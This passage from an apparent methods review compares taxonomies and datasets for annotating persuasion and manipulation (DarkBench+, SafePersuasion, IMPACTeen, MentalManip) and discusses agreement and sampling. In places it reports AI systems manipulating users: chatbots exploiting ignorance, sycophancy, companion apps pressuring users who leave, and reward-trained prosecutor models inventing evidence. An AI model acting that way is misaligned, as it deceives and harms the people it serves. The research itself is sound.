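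Liu, Jing and colleagues, in *DarkBench+*, start from dark patterns, a term from web design for interfaces that trick people into choices they didn't mean to make. Their benchmark has ten categories and 24 subcategories for chatbots. Six categories come from an earlier benchmark, DarkBench, including brand bias, user retention (keeping people attached to the chatbot) and sycophancy. The other four are new:

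- Asymmetry abuse: the model exploits a user's admitted ignorance to recommend something that benefits its developer or a third party.
- Substantive evasion: the model steers around a difficult question instead of answering it or admitting that it can't.
- Credibility hijacking: a reasoning model, which writes out its thinking before it answers, presents that thinking so as to seem more reliable than it is.
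- Sophistry: a reasoning model deliberately uses fallacies or selective evidence in that thinking.

Some of these would fail step 3 above. A transcript doesn't show whether a fallacy was deliberate, and an annotator may not know who profits from a recommendation. The benchmark also includes harmful generation, with a new subcategory for subtle stereotypes, which needn't involve trying to persuade the user.

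The separate categories are still useful. Liu and colleagues tested nearly 40 models and found user retention in 72% of Chinese and 75% of English responses to the prompts for that category. The figures for anthropomorphisation, in which a chatbot presents itself as human, were 4% and 2%. Reporting only the overall average of about 28% would have hidden both results. Subcategories also distinguish a chatbot that invents a friendship with the user from one that claims a personality, which is useful because a developer might want to fix only the first.

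### One sentence under three lists

Suppose a chatbot on a filter company's website writes: "You said you know nothing about filters, so take it from me: all your neighbours have bought ours, and until you do, your children are drinking poison."

| List | Labels | Where they apply |
|---|---|---|
| 25 techniques | Appeal to authority | "take it from me" |
| | Appeal to popularity | "all your neighbours have bought ours" |
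| | Appeal to fear, prejudice | "until you do, your children are drinking poison" |
| | Loaded language | "poison" |
| Eight cues drawn from El-Sayed and colleagues | Pressure to conform; appeal to fear | Whole response |
| DarkBench+ | Asymmetry abuse | Whole response |

The first label applies because Piskorski and colleagues' definition of appeal to authority includes speakers who cite themselves. Only DarkBench+ has a label for the chatbot's use of the customer's ignorance, but that label leaves out the neighbours and the poison. No conversion table could turn one set of labels into another, so a team testing a detector on a dataset with a different list usually has to relabel the texts. The choice of list should therefore depend on who will use the labels. The filter company's developers, for instance, may find "asymmetry abuse" more useful than four marked phrases.

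### Detail against consistency

A list that captures more of what a writer is doing tends to be harder to apply consistently. Stähelin and colleagues compared their intent-based list with a technique-based one that descends from the 18. The intent-based list groups its labels by what the writer wants to achieve:

- distort reality and rewrite the past
- shift blame and justify aggression
- delegitimise the opponent
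- manufacture consent and identity
- confuse and distract

Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance, was 0.309 when annotators used the intent-based list and 0.594 when they used the technique-based one. Both lists have 17 labels plus one for "no propaganda", so length can't explain the gap. The technique-based list is simpler in that annotators can find loaded language, for example, in the wording, whereas they have to infer an intent.

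The two lists weren't compared under quite the same conditions. All the tweets came from one collection about the war in Ukraine, but each list was applied to different propaganda tweets, and one set may have been harder to label. The technique-based list also comes from a project in which people checked labels suggested by a language model, a method that project found to raise agreement. If such suggestions raised the 0.594, part of that figure reflects agreement with the model.

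The researchers then trained four language models on each list, with 210 tweets for training, 90 for tuning and 200 for testing. Half of the tweets in each set were propaganda. The models had to predict one of six broad categories, including "no propaganda". The researchers prompted each model in two ways, and the table gives the better result. Weighted F1, unlike macro F1, counts each category in proportion to how common it is.

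| Model after training | Weighted F1, intent | Weighted F1, technique | Macro F1, intent | Macro F1, technique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.571 | 0.623 | 0.376 | 0.529 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.562 | 0.602 | 0.412 | 0.548 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.630 | 0.657 | 0.431 | 0.560 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.685 | 0.661 | 0.539 | 0.560 |

Stähelin and colleagues write that models trained on the higher-agreement list consistently did better. That is true for macro F1, but the best weighted F1 in the study, 0.685, came from a model trained on the intent-based list. "No propaganda" makes up half the test tweets and so half the weighted score, which means a model can get a good weighted score while confusing the kinds of propaganda with each other. I also wouldn't read much into a gap of 0.024 on 200 tweets from a single split, since that is a difference of roughly five tweets.

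Prompting the model to name the technique first and then the broad category usually lowered scores before training. After training, this prompt gave the best results for all four models on the technique-based list, but it clearly helped only GPT-4.1-nano on the intent-based list. A two-level list can therefore help a detector even when users only want the broad categories.

Stähelin and colleagues argue that agreement was low here because several intents were plausible at once, although low agreement often comes from careless annotators or vague instructions. In their example, a sarcastic tweet suggests that people excuse Nazis as long as the Nazis kill Russians and not Jews. Of seven annotators, two chose "distort reality", two "shift blame" and three "delegitimise the opponent". The tweet arguably does all three, since it paints Ukrainians as Nazis, draws on the history of the Second World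 War and makes the invasion look like self-defence. An annotator who can pick only one intent has to leave out the other two, however good the instructions are. The trained models also tended to confuse neighbouring intents, such as distorting reality and shifting blame, which fits this explanation.

The list itself probably caused some of the disagreement, though. It has two labels for guilt by association, one of them mainly for Nazi analogies, and five of its 17 labels belong to more than one broad category. Better definitions could fix the duplicate label but wouldn't settle the disagreement over the sarcastic tweet. Letting annotators give a second choice could help separate these two problems. If two annotators pick the same two labels in opposite order, they probably saw the same things in the text and ranked them differently.

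### Rare and overlapping techniques

Da San Martino and colleagues' annotators found 2,547 instances of loaded language but only 15 of straw man, too few for a reliable test score on straw man. Piskorski and colleagues' Bulgarian test set has one sentence with an appeal to time, so a detector's recall on that technique can only be 0 or 1.

More examples don't always make a rare technique easier to detect. Piskorski and colleagues' Polish classifier was trained on 71 sentences with an appeal to authority and 75 with exaggeration or minimisation, and reached an F1 of 0.61 on the first and 0.09 on the second. The test sets were small (12 and 21 sentences), but the gap is wide. An appeal to authority usually names the authority, whereas a reader needs to know the facts to recognise an exaggeration. Before a team merges or drops a rare technique, it should check whether a reader can recognise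 the technique from the text alone, because collecting more examples helps only if they can.

Some definitions overlap by design. Piskorski and colleagues describe a straw man as a type of red herring, and a conversation killer ("You can't change human nature") as a form of loaded language. Annotators need a rule for such pairs, such as choosing the narrower label. They also need enough context. The same researchers found straw men hard to label because annotators had to remember what the opponent had said earlier. In a dataset of single comments, the opponent's words may be missing, so the straw man label should probably be left out.

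### The "other" category

Without an "other" label, annotators who find an unlisted technique must give it the nearest label or leave it unlabelled. Noggle's small favour would be labelled "no technique", and a detector would learn that it is harmless. If annotators in a pilot can choose "other" and add a short note, the team can see which techniques the list is missing.

"Other" works badly as a class for a detector to predict because its texts have nothing in common except that they fit nowhere else. Stähelin and colleagues had this problem with "confuse and distract", which they describe as a catch-all. Its tweets ranged from PayPal bans to weapons deliveries, and the models assigned them to several other categories. A team can keep "other" in the released data and leave it out of training, provided it doesn't relabel those texts as free of persuasion.

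### One label or several

Whether a text needs several labels depends mostly on its length. In SemEval-2020 Task 11, only about 1.8% of annotations covered exactly the same span as an annotation for another technique, so the organisers treated the task as if each span had one label. Partial overlaps were much more common. For example, a long span that casts doubt on a politician may contain a two-word insult. When the organisers merged overlapping spans in the test set, the number of spans fell from 1,790 to 1,405.

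Annotators who label whole texts need to be able to mark more than one technique in each. The memes in Dimitrov and colleagues' dataset average 1.7 techniques each in the words alone and 2.6 with the image. If annotators had chosen one technique per meme, more than half of the labels that take the image into account would have been lost, and a detector that correctly found a second technique would have been marked wrong. Stähelin and colleagues asked annotators to mark every technique in a tweet and then pick the most prominent one, which takes longer but lets later users choose either set of labels.

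## Connecting the safety label to the technique labels

A team that has defined harm and chosen its techniques still has to decide how the two labels relate. Suppose an annotator marks a comment as an appeal to fear. Whether that already makes the comment harmful depends on the dataset's design, and there are three to choose from:

- Fixed mapping: every technique belongs to either the harmful or the harmless side, so the technique label determines the safety label.
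- Harm question first: the annotator answers yes or no to "Is this harmful?" and names techniques only after a yes.
- Separate judgements: the annotator looks for techniques in every text, judges harm in a question of its own, and may combine the answers in any way.

The three comments below are invented. In these examples, the toxicologist really gave this advice, nobody ran the survey, and the bacteria are real. The fixed mapping in the table is from SafePersuasion, and the other two columns are based on an annotator who knows these facts.

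| Comment | Fixed mapping | Harm question first | Separate judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The county toxicologist advises against giving this water to babies." | Authority appeal, so manipulation | Not harmful; no technique recorded | Authority appeal; not harmful |
| "A survey of 4,000 homes found lead poisoning in one child in five." | Empirical evidence, so rational persuasion | Harmful; technique recorded if the list has one for invented evidence | Empirical evidence; harmful |
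| "Don't drink the tap water tonight. It has E. coli in it, which can kill a baby." | Negative emotional appeal, so manipulation | Not harmful; no technique recorded | Negative emotional appeal; not harmful |

These cases are deliberately hard for a fixed mapping. If the annotator didn't know the survey was invented, it would probably be labelled harmless under all three designs. But a fixed mapping would label it harmless even if the annotator did know, and nobody could discover the problem from the finished dataset, because it would contain no appeals to fear labelled harmless and no evidence labelled harmful.

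Annotators who label harm first save work, because they can skip the technique labels for harmless texts. The annotators of the film dialogues in the first section worked in this order. But the labels then don't show how often harmless texts use the same techniques. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless texts, and annotators find an appeal to fear in 300 of the harmful ones. If no harmless text appeals to fear, then every text that does is harmful, but if 300 harmless texts also appeal to fear, then only half of the texts that do are harmful. The labels would be the same in both cases. Because they mark appeals to fear only in harmful texts, a detector trained on them may well flag the E. coli warning as harmful.

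Annotators can fill this gap by judging harm separately from technique. ChatbotManip's annotators rated manipulation and techniques separately, and *When Words Wear Masks* (Singhal and Joshi, 2026) similarly separates the motives of hate speakers from the possible consequences for society. Separate judgements take more of the annotators' time, and they rely on a judgement of harm that people find hard to make consistently.

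### How SafePersuasion was built

Kong and colleagues put four techniques under rational persuasion and six under manipulation. Annotators could also choose "others" on either side.

| Technique | What the writer does | Comments |
|---|---|---|
| **Rational persuasion** | | **1,165** |
| Logical appeal | Supports a claim by reasoning | 723 |
| Persuasive inquiry | Asks questions that prompt the reader to reflect | 196 |
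| Empirical evidence | Cites data, statistics or facts | 101 |
| Personal disclosure | Shares a personal story, experience or opinion | 65 |
| Others | | 80 |
| **Manipulation** | | **722** |
| Negative emotional appeal | Stirs guilt, fear, regret or shame | 418 |
| Othering | Sets "us" against "them" | 163 |
| Social conformity | Uses people's wish to fit in with their group | 33 |
| Scarcity | Creates a sense of shortage or urgency | 18 |
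| Authority appeal | Justifies a claim by an authority's name or opinion | 7 |
| Status quo bias | Uses people's preference for things as they are | 3 |
| Others | | 80 |

The comments come from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. Kong and colleagues kept comments of 70 to 200 characters with at least five upvotes, and took no more than five from the same post. After they also removed profanity, toxic comments and phrases such as "I agree", 18,160 comments remained.

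The researchers then used two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, to remove comments the models classified as not persuasion and sort the rest into 5,315 candidates for rational persuasion and 1,381 for manipulation. From these they randomly drew 900 and 1,100, respectively. They had chosen the two models by testing three on only 30 comments. The sorting was rough, since the annotators must have labelled at least 265 of the 1,100 manipulation candidates as rational persuasion, even if every comment they discarded was among those 1,100.

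Two of the paper's authors labelled the comments. They first decided whether a comment was rational persuasion or manipulation, then picked the technique that stood out most. They labelled six batches of 50 comments independently and discussed their differences for one to three hours after each batch. In the last two batches, they agreed on the safety label for 85% to 89% of comments, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.69 to 0.71. They then divided the other 1,700 comments between them, so each of those has only one person's label. They removed about 110 comments that weren't persuasion or made no sense without their thread. The research plan, *Persuasion and Safety in the Era of Generative AI*, had set a target of roughly 1,000 comments each for rational persuasion and manipulation.

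A kappa of 0.70 is respectable for such a subjective task, but with 50 comments in a batch, its margin of error is about ±0.2. The two annotators had also helped design the taxonomy and spent hours aligning their views, so annotators who had only the written definitions would probably agree less.

Kong and colleagues report no agreement figure for the techniques. Instead, they show that the two annotators used each technique about equally often when working alone. This is weak evidence of agreement because they were labelling different comments, and they could still disagree about which techniques appear in the same comment.

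### What SafePersuasion's counts mean for a detector

Negative emotional appeal and othering make up 581 of the 722 manipulative comments. A detector that caught all 581 and nothing else would have perfect precision, a recall of 0.80 and an F1 of 0.89 on the safety label. A team that reported only the safety score would not see that the detector had missed every case of scarcity, social conformity, authority appeal and status quo bias.

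Reddit users may use the other four techniques more often than the imbalance suggests, because the selection process may have affected the proportions, as Kong and colleagues acknowledge. The prompt they gave the two filtering models contained three examples of manipulation. One warned of poverty and uselessness, another made a sweeping accusation against white people, and the third threatened to assume that the reader was rejecting the facts. None cited an authority or defended the status quo, so the models may have selected few comments of those kinds as candidates for manipulation. The 200-character limit may also have mattered, since it leaves little room to quote an expert.

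Seven authority appeals in 1,887 comments is still surprisingly few for a debating forum. The order of the questions may be another reason. An annotator who thinks a comment cites an expert fairly will first choose "rational persuasion", which rules out "authority appeal" because that label belongs to the other category. The annotator then has to choose empirical evidence, logical appeal or "others". If that happened often, the seven are only the authority appeals that the annotators disapproved of, and the dataset can't be used to study how people cite authorities in general.

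The two "others" groups have a similar problem. Annotators used "others" for techniques missing from the list and for comments they couldn't agree on. Someone who wants to extend the taxonomy would have to reread all 160 comments to separate the new techniques from the disputes.

### Testing the printed examples

Kong and colleagues print one example for each technique. The examples of rational techniques mostly fit their definitions. The example of empirical evidence, a comment in favour of keeping Rohypnol illegal, contains no data and could just as well be labelled a logical appeal, but the safety label would be the same either way.

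The example of negative emotional appeal is a clear case: the writer tells someone to see a psychologist and warns that few people will want to associate with them. The other manipulative examples are more doubtful:

- Othering: "And then when they're released, they have no job, no home", the comment begins, and it adds that they are then more likely to harm themselves or society. The definition requires a contrast between a good in-group and a bad out-group. This comment seems to be about prisoners, and it could easily be an argument for helping them.
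- Status quo bias: the writer insists that taxing guns "is now, and will always be, perfectly constitutional" and tells the reader to ask a lawyer. That is a claim about the law, not an appeal to people's dislike of change. If it needs a manipulative label, authority appeal is closer.
- Social conformity: the writer reports that most young women in Germany shave and that others often ridicule those who don't. If the thread was about whether such a norm exists, this is evidence, and the writer even limits it to the country they know.
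- Authority appeal: the writer quotes Alfred Nobel's prediction that dynamite would bring peace sooner than "a thousand world conventions", then asks, "Need I say more?" Nobel died in 1896. After two world wars, the quotation may well be a sarcastic counterexample, used to refute someone who thinks that terrible weapons prevent war.
- Scarcity: a 26-year-old advises someone to go out and have fun, since we'll all be dead in a hundred years. This does suggest that time is short, but it's hard to see whose reasoning it weakens.

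The missing threads explain some of these problems, and Kong and colleagues list the lack of context among their limitations. The instructions may explain others, because annotators had to use a listed technique wherever possible and keep "others" as a last resort. Six examples are too few to estimate an error rate, but the researchers picked them to show what the labels mean, and the status quo example is one of only three in the dataset.

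### SafePersuasion's detector scores

Kong and colleagues tested three models from 2024 and 2025 on the safety label, without further training. Each model received the definitions, either alone or with two randomly chosen examples of each kind. The scores leave out a few comments that Llama and Claude refused to label. The last row is calculated from the dataset's counts.

| Model | Prompt | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
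|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Definitions | 0.731 | 0.615 | 0.795 | 0.693 |
| GPT-4.1 | Definitions and examples | 0.749 | 0.657 | 0.722 | 0.688 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Definitions | 0.661 | 0.534 | 0.899 | 0.670 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Definitions and examples | 0.730 | 0.667 | 0.588 | 0.625 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Definitions | 0.582 | 0.472 | 0.890 | 0.617 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Definitions and examples | 0.698 | 0.580 | 0.768 | 0.661 |
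| Always "manipulation" | – | 0.383 | 0.383 | 1.000 | 0.553 |

Given only definitions, GPT-4.1 found about 574 of the 722 manipulative comments and wrongly flagged about 359 of the 1,165 rational ones. Asking it to think step by step raised its recall to 0.841 but slightly lowered its accuracy. Llama's accuracy was 0.582, lower than the 0.617 a program would get by always answering "rational persuasion".

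The definitions only loosely separate the two labels. Given the definitions alone, Claude flagged about 1,200 comments as manipulation. When it also had four examples, it flagged about 640.

The models were worse at identifying techniques than their scores suggest. Kong and colleagues gave them only manipulative comments for this task, so the models didn't have to predict the safety label, and dropped "others" and the two rarest techniques. Of the 632 remaining comments, 418 were negative emotional appeals, so a program that always gave that answer would be right 66% of the time. The best model, Claude with examples, was right 67% of the time. Its macro F1 was 0.49, well above the 0.20 that the constant answer would get, so it could identify some of the smaller classes, but in doing so it made errors on the largest one.

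No scores for newer models seem to have been published. The two annotators agreed on at most 89% of comments, so a newer model that scored 95% against their labels would probably have learned their personal labelling habits.

### Can a technique settle whether a text is harmful?

Kong and colleagues based their mapping on earlier research. El-Sayed and colleagues had classed negative emotional appeals, othering and social conformity as manipulative. Other studies had traced authority appeals, scarcity and status quo bias to mental shortcuts, which people use instead of weighing reasons. Kong and colleagues classed techniques that rely on reflection or logic as rational. The resulting safety label records process harm.

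A fixed mapping also leaves less room for bias, since annotators who judge harm directly may be harder on views they dislike. It makes the meaning of the safety label clear. If the technique labels are good, users who disagree with the mapping can change it, for example by moving authority appeals to the rational side.

The toxicologist, the survey and the E. coli warning are reasons not to infer the safety label from the technique label. Most people can't test their own water, so a toxicologist's advice is a good reason to avoid it. An invented survey statistic would count as empirical evidence, and therefore as safe, because Kong and colleagues deliberately left misinformation out of their taxonomy. The E. coli warning frightens people because the danger itself is frightening.

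The E. coli warning matters most for SafePersuasion, because negative emotional appeals make up 58% of its manipulative comments. Its definition of these appeals covers any text that stirs negative emotions. The Google DeepMind study's narrower definition requires an exaggerated or invented danger, so it would exclude the warning, and a fixed mapping from technique labels to the safety label would then work. But annotators would have to check whether the danger was exaggerated or invented, so they would already be judging harm when they assigned the technique label.

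A second fixed mapping shows how much the safety labels depend on the criterion chosen. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) divides 42 techniques into 31 acceptable ("aligned") ones and 11 that are "misaligned" because they distort the facts or coerce the listener. Both teams drew on *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them* (2024), which lists 40 techniques and separates ethical from unethical ones by whether they have negative effects on the recipient. Even so, Wei and colleagues classify close equivalents of four of SafePersuasion's six manipulative techniques as acceptable. Applying their mapping to SafePersuasion would make up to 476 of the 722 manipulative comments acceptable. The true number would be lower, because some of the negative emotional appeals would count as threats or "discouragement", which Wei and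 colleagues classify as misaligned.

Muir, Dewdney and colleagues (2025), in *Social Influence across conversational contexts*, instead asked 164 members of the public in the UK to imagine that someone was trying to talk them into something they were reluctant to do, such as handing over money. The participants then rated 40 techniques for harm, from 1 (harmless) to 7 (harmful).

| Technique | SafePersuasion | List of 42 techniques | Mean harm rating from the public |
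|---|---|---|---|
| Presenting evidence | Rational | Aligned | 2.4 |
| Reminding someone of scarcity | Manipulation | Aligned | 2.8 |
| Invoking authority | Manipulation | Aligned | 3.0 for one's own credentials, 3.9 for a superior |
| Referring to social norms | Manipulation | Aligned | 3.2 |
| Making someone feel guilty | Manipulation | Aligned | 4.6 |
| Threatening | No label | Misaligned | 6.2 |
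| Inventing evidence | No label | Misaligned | Not rated |

The public's ratings support SafePersuasion on guilt but contradict it on scarcity, which people considered about as harmless as personal disclosure (2.75). Muir and colleagues also sorted the individual ratings into a persuasive cluster and a manipulative-coercive cluster. Eighteen techniques fell mainly into the persuasive cluster and twelve into the manipulative-coercive one, while ten, including references to social norms, didn't fit clearly into either. Even for guilt, 30 of 160 ratings were in the persuasive cluster.

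Participants gave their opinions on short descriptions and saw no actual messages. Real messages would add further variation, since a mild reminder of a promise and a cruel one can use the same technique. The ratings also raise a problem for definitions that treat manipulation as hidden influence. Participants expected to have the most trouble detecting a speaker's intentions when the speaker was being friendly and helpful, which was also the technique they rated least harmful.

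Wei and colleagues' experiment shows what SafePersuasion's mapping can miss. They trained small language models to act as prosecutors in historical trials from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, and rewarded them for raising a simulated juror's belief that the defendant was guilty. Each trial came with a fixed list of evidence, so a model judge could check whether the prosecutor had invented anything. When the juror was sceptical, fabricated claims rose from about one per trial to more than six after 100 training steps.

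One claim the researchers tested concerned the 1804 trial of a man accused of murder during a ghost scare in Hammersmith. The claim was that nobody had reported seeing a phantom that night. It sounds like an ordinary factual statement, so an annotator using SafePersuasion's taxonomy would probably label it empirical evidence. The rise in fabricated claims would then look like a rise in rational persuasion.

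The second mapping also has weaknesses. It classes time pressure as acceptable, even though it defines it as "pressuring someone to make a choice", and it accepts priming, which it describes as often unconscious. Anyone concerned with process harm would count both as manipulation. Wei and colleagues have good reason to focus on distortion and coercion, because their trials let them check the facts, which an annotator with a single Reddit comment can't do.

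### IMPACTeen's separate questions

Szczęsny and colleagues had the language model DeepSeek-V3 write IMPACTeen's scenes in Polish, and annotators edited 563 of them to make them sound more natural. The English version is a machine translation.

Annotators answered up to ten questions about each text. They ticked which of 20 techniques it used, such as guilt, fear, flattery, humour and gratitude, and listed what might happen if the teenager gave in. They then rated how serious those consequences would be for the teenager, from 1 (minimal or none) to 5 (serious). In 474 of the 5,100 answers, the annotator saw no social influence in the text and skipped everything except a rating of their own confidence.

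No technique on the list is harmful by definition. A father who makes his son feel guilty about not revising could get "guilt" and a severity of 1, while a friend who flatters him into shoplifting could get "flattery" and a 5. SafePersuasion would label the father's message manipulative and has no label for the friend's flattery. However, IMPACTeen's rating covers only harm from the outcome. An annotator who thinks the father has wronged his son, even though revising will do the boy good, can record this only in the comment box.

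The annotators came from five groups: teenagers (aged 18 and 19), parents, teachers, psychologists and communication experts. Each group had five members, and each text went to one person from every group. The dataset could show whether some techniques go with more serious consequences, and whether teenagers and adults judge severity differently. Neither Szczęsny and colleagues nor the companion study, *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues, 2026), reports these results. But the individual answers that Szczęsny and colleagues released include the annotator's group, techniques and severity rating, so anyone can calculate the average severity for each technique and group.

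The averages by technique would need careful interpretation. Texts with social influence have 1.8 final technique labels on average but only one severity rating per annotator, so it's unclear which technique the rating belongs to. The consequences also depend on what the teenager is asked to do. If the writing model often used guilt in scenes about schoolwork and flattery in scenes about expensive brands, guilt might look milder than it is. The researchers released the topic, relationship and goal they specified for each text, so an analyst could compare techniques within the same kind of scene.

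Comparisons between groups are easier because all five groups rated the same texts. But with five people in each group, one teenager who rated unusually severely could noticeably shift the teenagers' average.

Severity also had the lowest agreement of the five rated questions. Four of the scores below are weighted kappas, which penalise large differences between two ratings more than small ones. The kappa for whether the teenager gave in is unweighted.

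| Question | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Did the teenager give in? | 0.914 |
| How strongly did the teenager resist? | 0.680 |
| How clearly is social influence present? | 0.414 |
| How clear is the influencer's intention? | 0.303 |
| How serious would the consequences be? | 0.143 |

The contrast between the top and bottom rows is partly due to the "hard to assess" option. Annotators chose it 2,032 times when asked whether the teenager gave in, so the score of 0.914 covers mainly the clear cases. They chose it only 115 times for severity, because they were willing to guess how serious the consequences would be, and their guesses differed.

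Some of that disagreement may be a real difference between the groups. Every comparison is between people from different groups, such as a parent and a psychologist, because no two members of the same group rated the same text. The agreement score of 0.143 could be low because parents consistently saw more danger than psychologists, or because everyone answered erratically. Having two teenagers and two parents rate some of the same texts would have helped separate these explanations.

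Szczęsny and colleagues measured the overlap between two annotators' technique lists by dividing the number of techniques on both lists by the number on at least one. In the scene about Kuba's ripped jeans, the teenager ticked four techniques and the communication expert ticked three. They shared two of the five different techniques, an overlap of 0.4. The average across the dataset was 0.359, so that scene is fairly typical.

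Judgements of consequences can also change with practice. Markiewicz and colleagues had annotators label 150 of the texts twice, before and after the main round of about 175 texts each. The psychologists and communication experts listed 2.28 consequences per text the first time and 3.27 the second, while the other groups barely changed (2.45 and 2.51). Annotators also became more likely to describe a consequence as possible rather than certain. The researchers don't report whether the severity ratings changed too. If they did, part of the disagreement over severity could come from how experienced the annotators were when they labelled a text.

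Szczęsny and colleagues set final labels only for the techniques. To train a detector of serious consequences, a team has to combine the five severity ratings itself or train on the individual ratings. With agreement this low, the average rating would be a rough estimate at best.

### When to use each design

A fixed mapping from technique labels to the safety label suits an organisation that has already decided which techniques it won't accept. If a shop forbids its chatbot to invent deadlines, annotators don't need to judge whether each invented deadline did any harm. The definitions should state what is wrong with the technique, as in "gives a false deadline" rather than "mentions a deadline", and annotators need enough facts to tell whether a deadline is false. It's better to collect only the technique labels and work out the safety label from them afterwards. Annotators can then mark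 an appeal to authority without first having to call it manipulation, and later users can change the mapping.

Asking about harm first makes sense when money is short and the main aim is to explain why particular messages are harmful, as a moderator must when removing a post. The team should still label techniques in a random sample of the harmless texts. If 30% of harmless texts appeal to fear, a sample of 200 will contain about 60 that do, enough for the team to see that an appeal to fear alone is a poor sign of harm.

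Researchers who want to know whether a technique predicts harm need separate judgements of technique and harm. IMPACTeen's low agreement on severity suggests that several people should rate each text, including more than one from any group the researchers want to compare. Researchers also need to specify whether they are asking about process or outcome, since an annotator could reasonably answer the two questions differently for the father whose son hasn't revised.

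A team that is unsure whether to infer harm from the technique labels can start by having annotators judge harm separately on a few hundred texts, then check the results for each technique. If annotators judge 58 of 60 appeals to fear harmful, a rule that labels every appeal to fear as harmful will mislabel only two of them. If they judge 35 harmful, the rule will mislabel 25, and the team should keep asking about harm separately.

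## Collecting text that contains enough manipulation

Manipulation is rare in ordinary conversation, so annotators who read a random sample spend nearly all their time on harmless text. If 2% of a site's comments are manipulative, a team needs about 50,000 random comments to find 1,000 manipulative ones. If three annotators each spend 30 seconds on every comment, the work takes 1,250 hours. If one manipulative comment in forty uses false urgency, the team needs to read about 200,000 comments to find 100 examples of that technique.

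The 2% is only an assumption, but researchers have counted hate speech more carefully, and it is rarer than that. Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) drew 240,000 random tweets from a single day in September 2022 for *HateDay*. Their 36 annotators labelled 20,000 tweets each. They found hate speech in 0.7% of the 240,000, or roughly 1,700 tweets.

Few teams can afford this. Most choose a source where manipulation is common, search for telltale words, or use a model to find likely examples or write new ones. All these methods raise the share of manipulation in the dataset, but they favour some kinds over others.

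### Rich sources and keyword searches

Companion chatbots are a rich source of manipulative text. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) found emotional manipulation in 374 of 1,000 replies that five apps gave when a user said goodbye. The share ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz, while a sixth app, Flourish, had none. At the average rate, about 2,700 replies would yield 1,000 manipulative ones. But these replies all respond to a user who wants to leave, so a detector trained on them may miss a chatbot that pressures its user into buying a subscription.

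*SELF-PERCEPT* (2025) took its dialogues from reality shows, on the grounds that films follow tropes and that real manipulation often involves more than two people. But reality shows are cast and edited, and they probably contain more conflict than most households.

A keyword search works on any source, but it finds only manipulation that uses the listed words. Tonneau, Quinta de Castro and colleagues (2024), in *NaijaHate*, measured this problem for hate speech on Nigerian Twitter. They compiled 89 hateful keywords and 45 names for groups that hate speech in Nigeria often targets. The table shows three of the four samples they labelled.

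| How they chose the tweets | Tweets | Hateful | Hateful tweets with none of the keywords |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 1,607 | About a third | 7.5% |
| Classifier, in 25 rounds | 2,500 | 25% | 72.5% |
| At random | 30,000 | 0.16% | 93.8% |

Only about 6% of the hateful tweets in the random sample contained a keyword. This figure is imprecise because it is based on about 48 hateful tweets, but the keyword list clearly missed most of the hate speech.

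The classifier sample came from active learning, in which a model helps choose its own training examples. The researchers trained a classifier on the keyword sample and ran it on 100 million tweets. Annotators labelled 100 tweets from the top-scoring tenth, and the researchers then retrained the classifier. They repeated this cycle 25 times. The resulting sample had nearly as high a share of hate speech as the keyword sample, in much more varied wording.

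Rahman, Murthy and colleagues (2021), in *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection*, used pooling instead. They trained five types of model on five older datasets, then labelled a random sample of the tweets that any model scored above a threshold. They had found that labelling only the top-ranked tweets gave less variety. About 14% of the labelled tweets were hateful.

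Manipulation is probably harder to search for than hate speech, because a sentence like "I'd hate to see you become the only parent who didn't help" contains no suspicious words. Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, found that selective sampling inflated detectors' scores, and that the effect was larger in datasets with more implicit abuse.

### How Wang and colleagues built MentalManip

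Wang and colleagues combined a source rich in manipulation, a phrase search and a model filter. Later researchers have reused their phrases and dialogues, so the details also matter for later work.

| Stage | Dialogues |
|---|---|
| Exchanges in a collection of 617 film scripts | 220,579 |
| Matched a key phrase | 1,406 |
| Flagged by GPT-4, then selected by a second classifier | 3,739 |
| Sent to annotators, after the removal of duplicates and broken dialogues | 4,876 |
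| Kept after a quality review | 4,000 |
| Same answer from all three annotators on manipulation | 2,915 |

The researchers searched the web for "phrases manipulative people use" and reduced the results to 175 key phrases. Some suggest manipulation, such as "you would do it if you love me", but "i do not remember" could appear in any conversation. A dialogue matched if one sentence contained enough of a phrase's words. The threshold was 100% for phrases of up to four words and 70% for phrases of more than ten.

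They also asked GPT-4 Turbo to flag manipulative dialogues in the whole collection. They checked 1,378 of the flagged dialogues and judged only 464 (34%) to be manipulative. They used all 1,378, including the false alarms, to train BERT, a small language model, to tell manipulation from general toxicity. BERT then filtered the dialogues that GPT-4 Turbo had flagged. A dialogue could therefore reach the annotators only if it contained a key phrase or if both models selected it.

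Seventeen college students labelled the dialogues, three to each, by answering four questions:

1. Does the dialogue contain manipulation?
2. If so, which of 11 techniques does the manipulator use? (up to three)
3. If there is manipulation, is there a victim?
4. If so, which of five vulnerabilities does the manipulator exploit? (up to two)

The vulnerabilities are naivety, dependency, low self-esteem, taking too much blame (over-responsibility) and assuming that hurtful behaviour must have a good reason (over-intellectualisation). One technique, "persuasion or seduction", includes logical reasoning that makes someone lower their defences. This label makes sense only because annotators have already decided that the dialogue is manipulative.

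On the first question, the annotators reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.596. Fleiss' kappa measures agreement among more than two annotators, corrected for chance. A majority of annotators called 2,818 of the 4,000 dialogues manipulative.

A technique became a final label if at least two annotators chose it. Wang and colleagues report that 53.9% of the dialogues have a technique label, or 60.0% of those on which all three annotators agreed about manipulation. Both percentages are out of totals that include harmless dialogues, which can't have a technique label. Among the manipulative dialogues alone, the shares are 76% (2,154 of 2,818) and 87% (1,748 of 2,016). The other 664 manipulative dialogues in the full dataset have no technique label because the annotators didn't agree on one, so anyone training a detector should not treat them as examples of "no technique".

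The annotators reported three other difficulties. They recognised some films, such as *The Talented Mr. Ripley*, and knew more about the characters than the dialogue showed. Sometimes both characters were manipulating each other. After long sessions, the annotators began to see manipulation too readily. The high proportion of manipulative dialogues in the dataset, 70%, must have made this worse.

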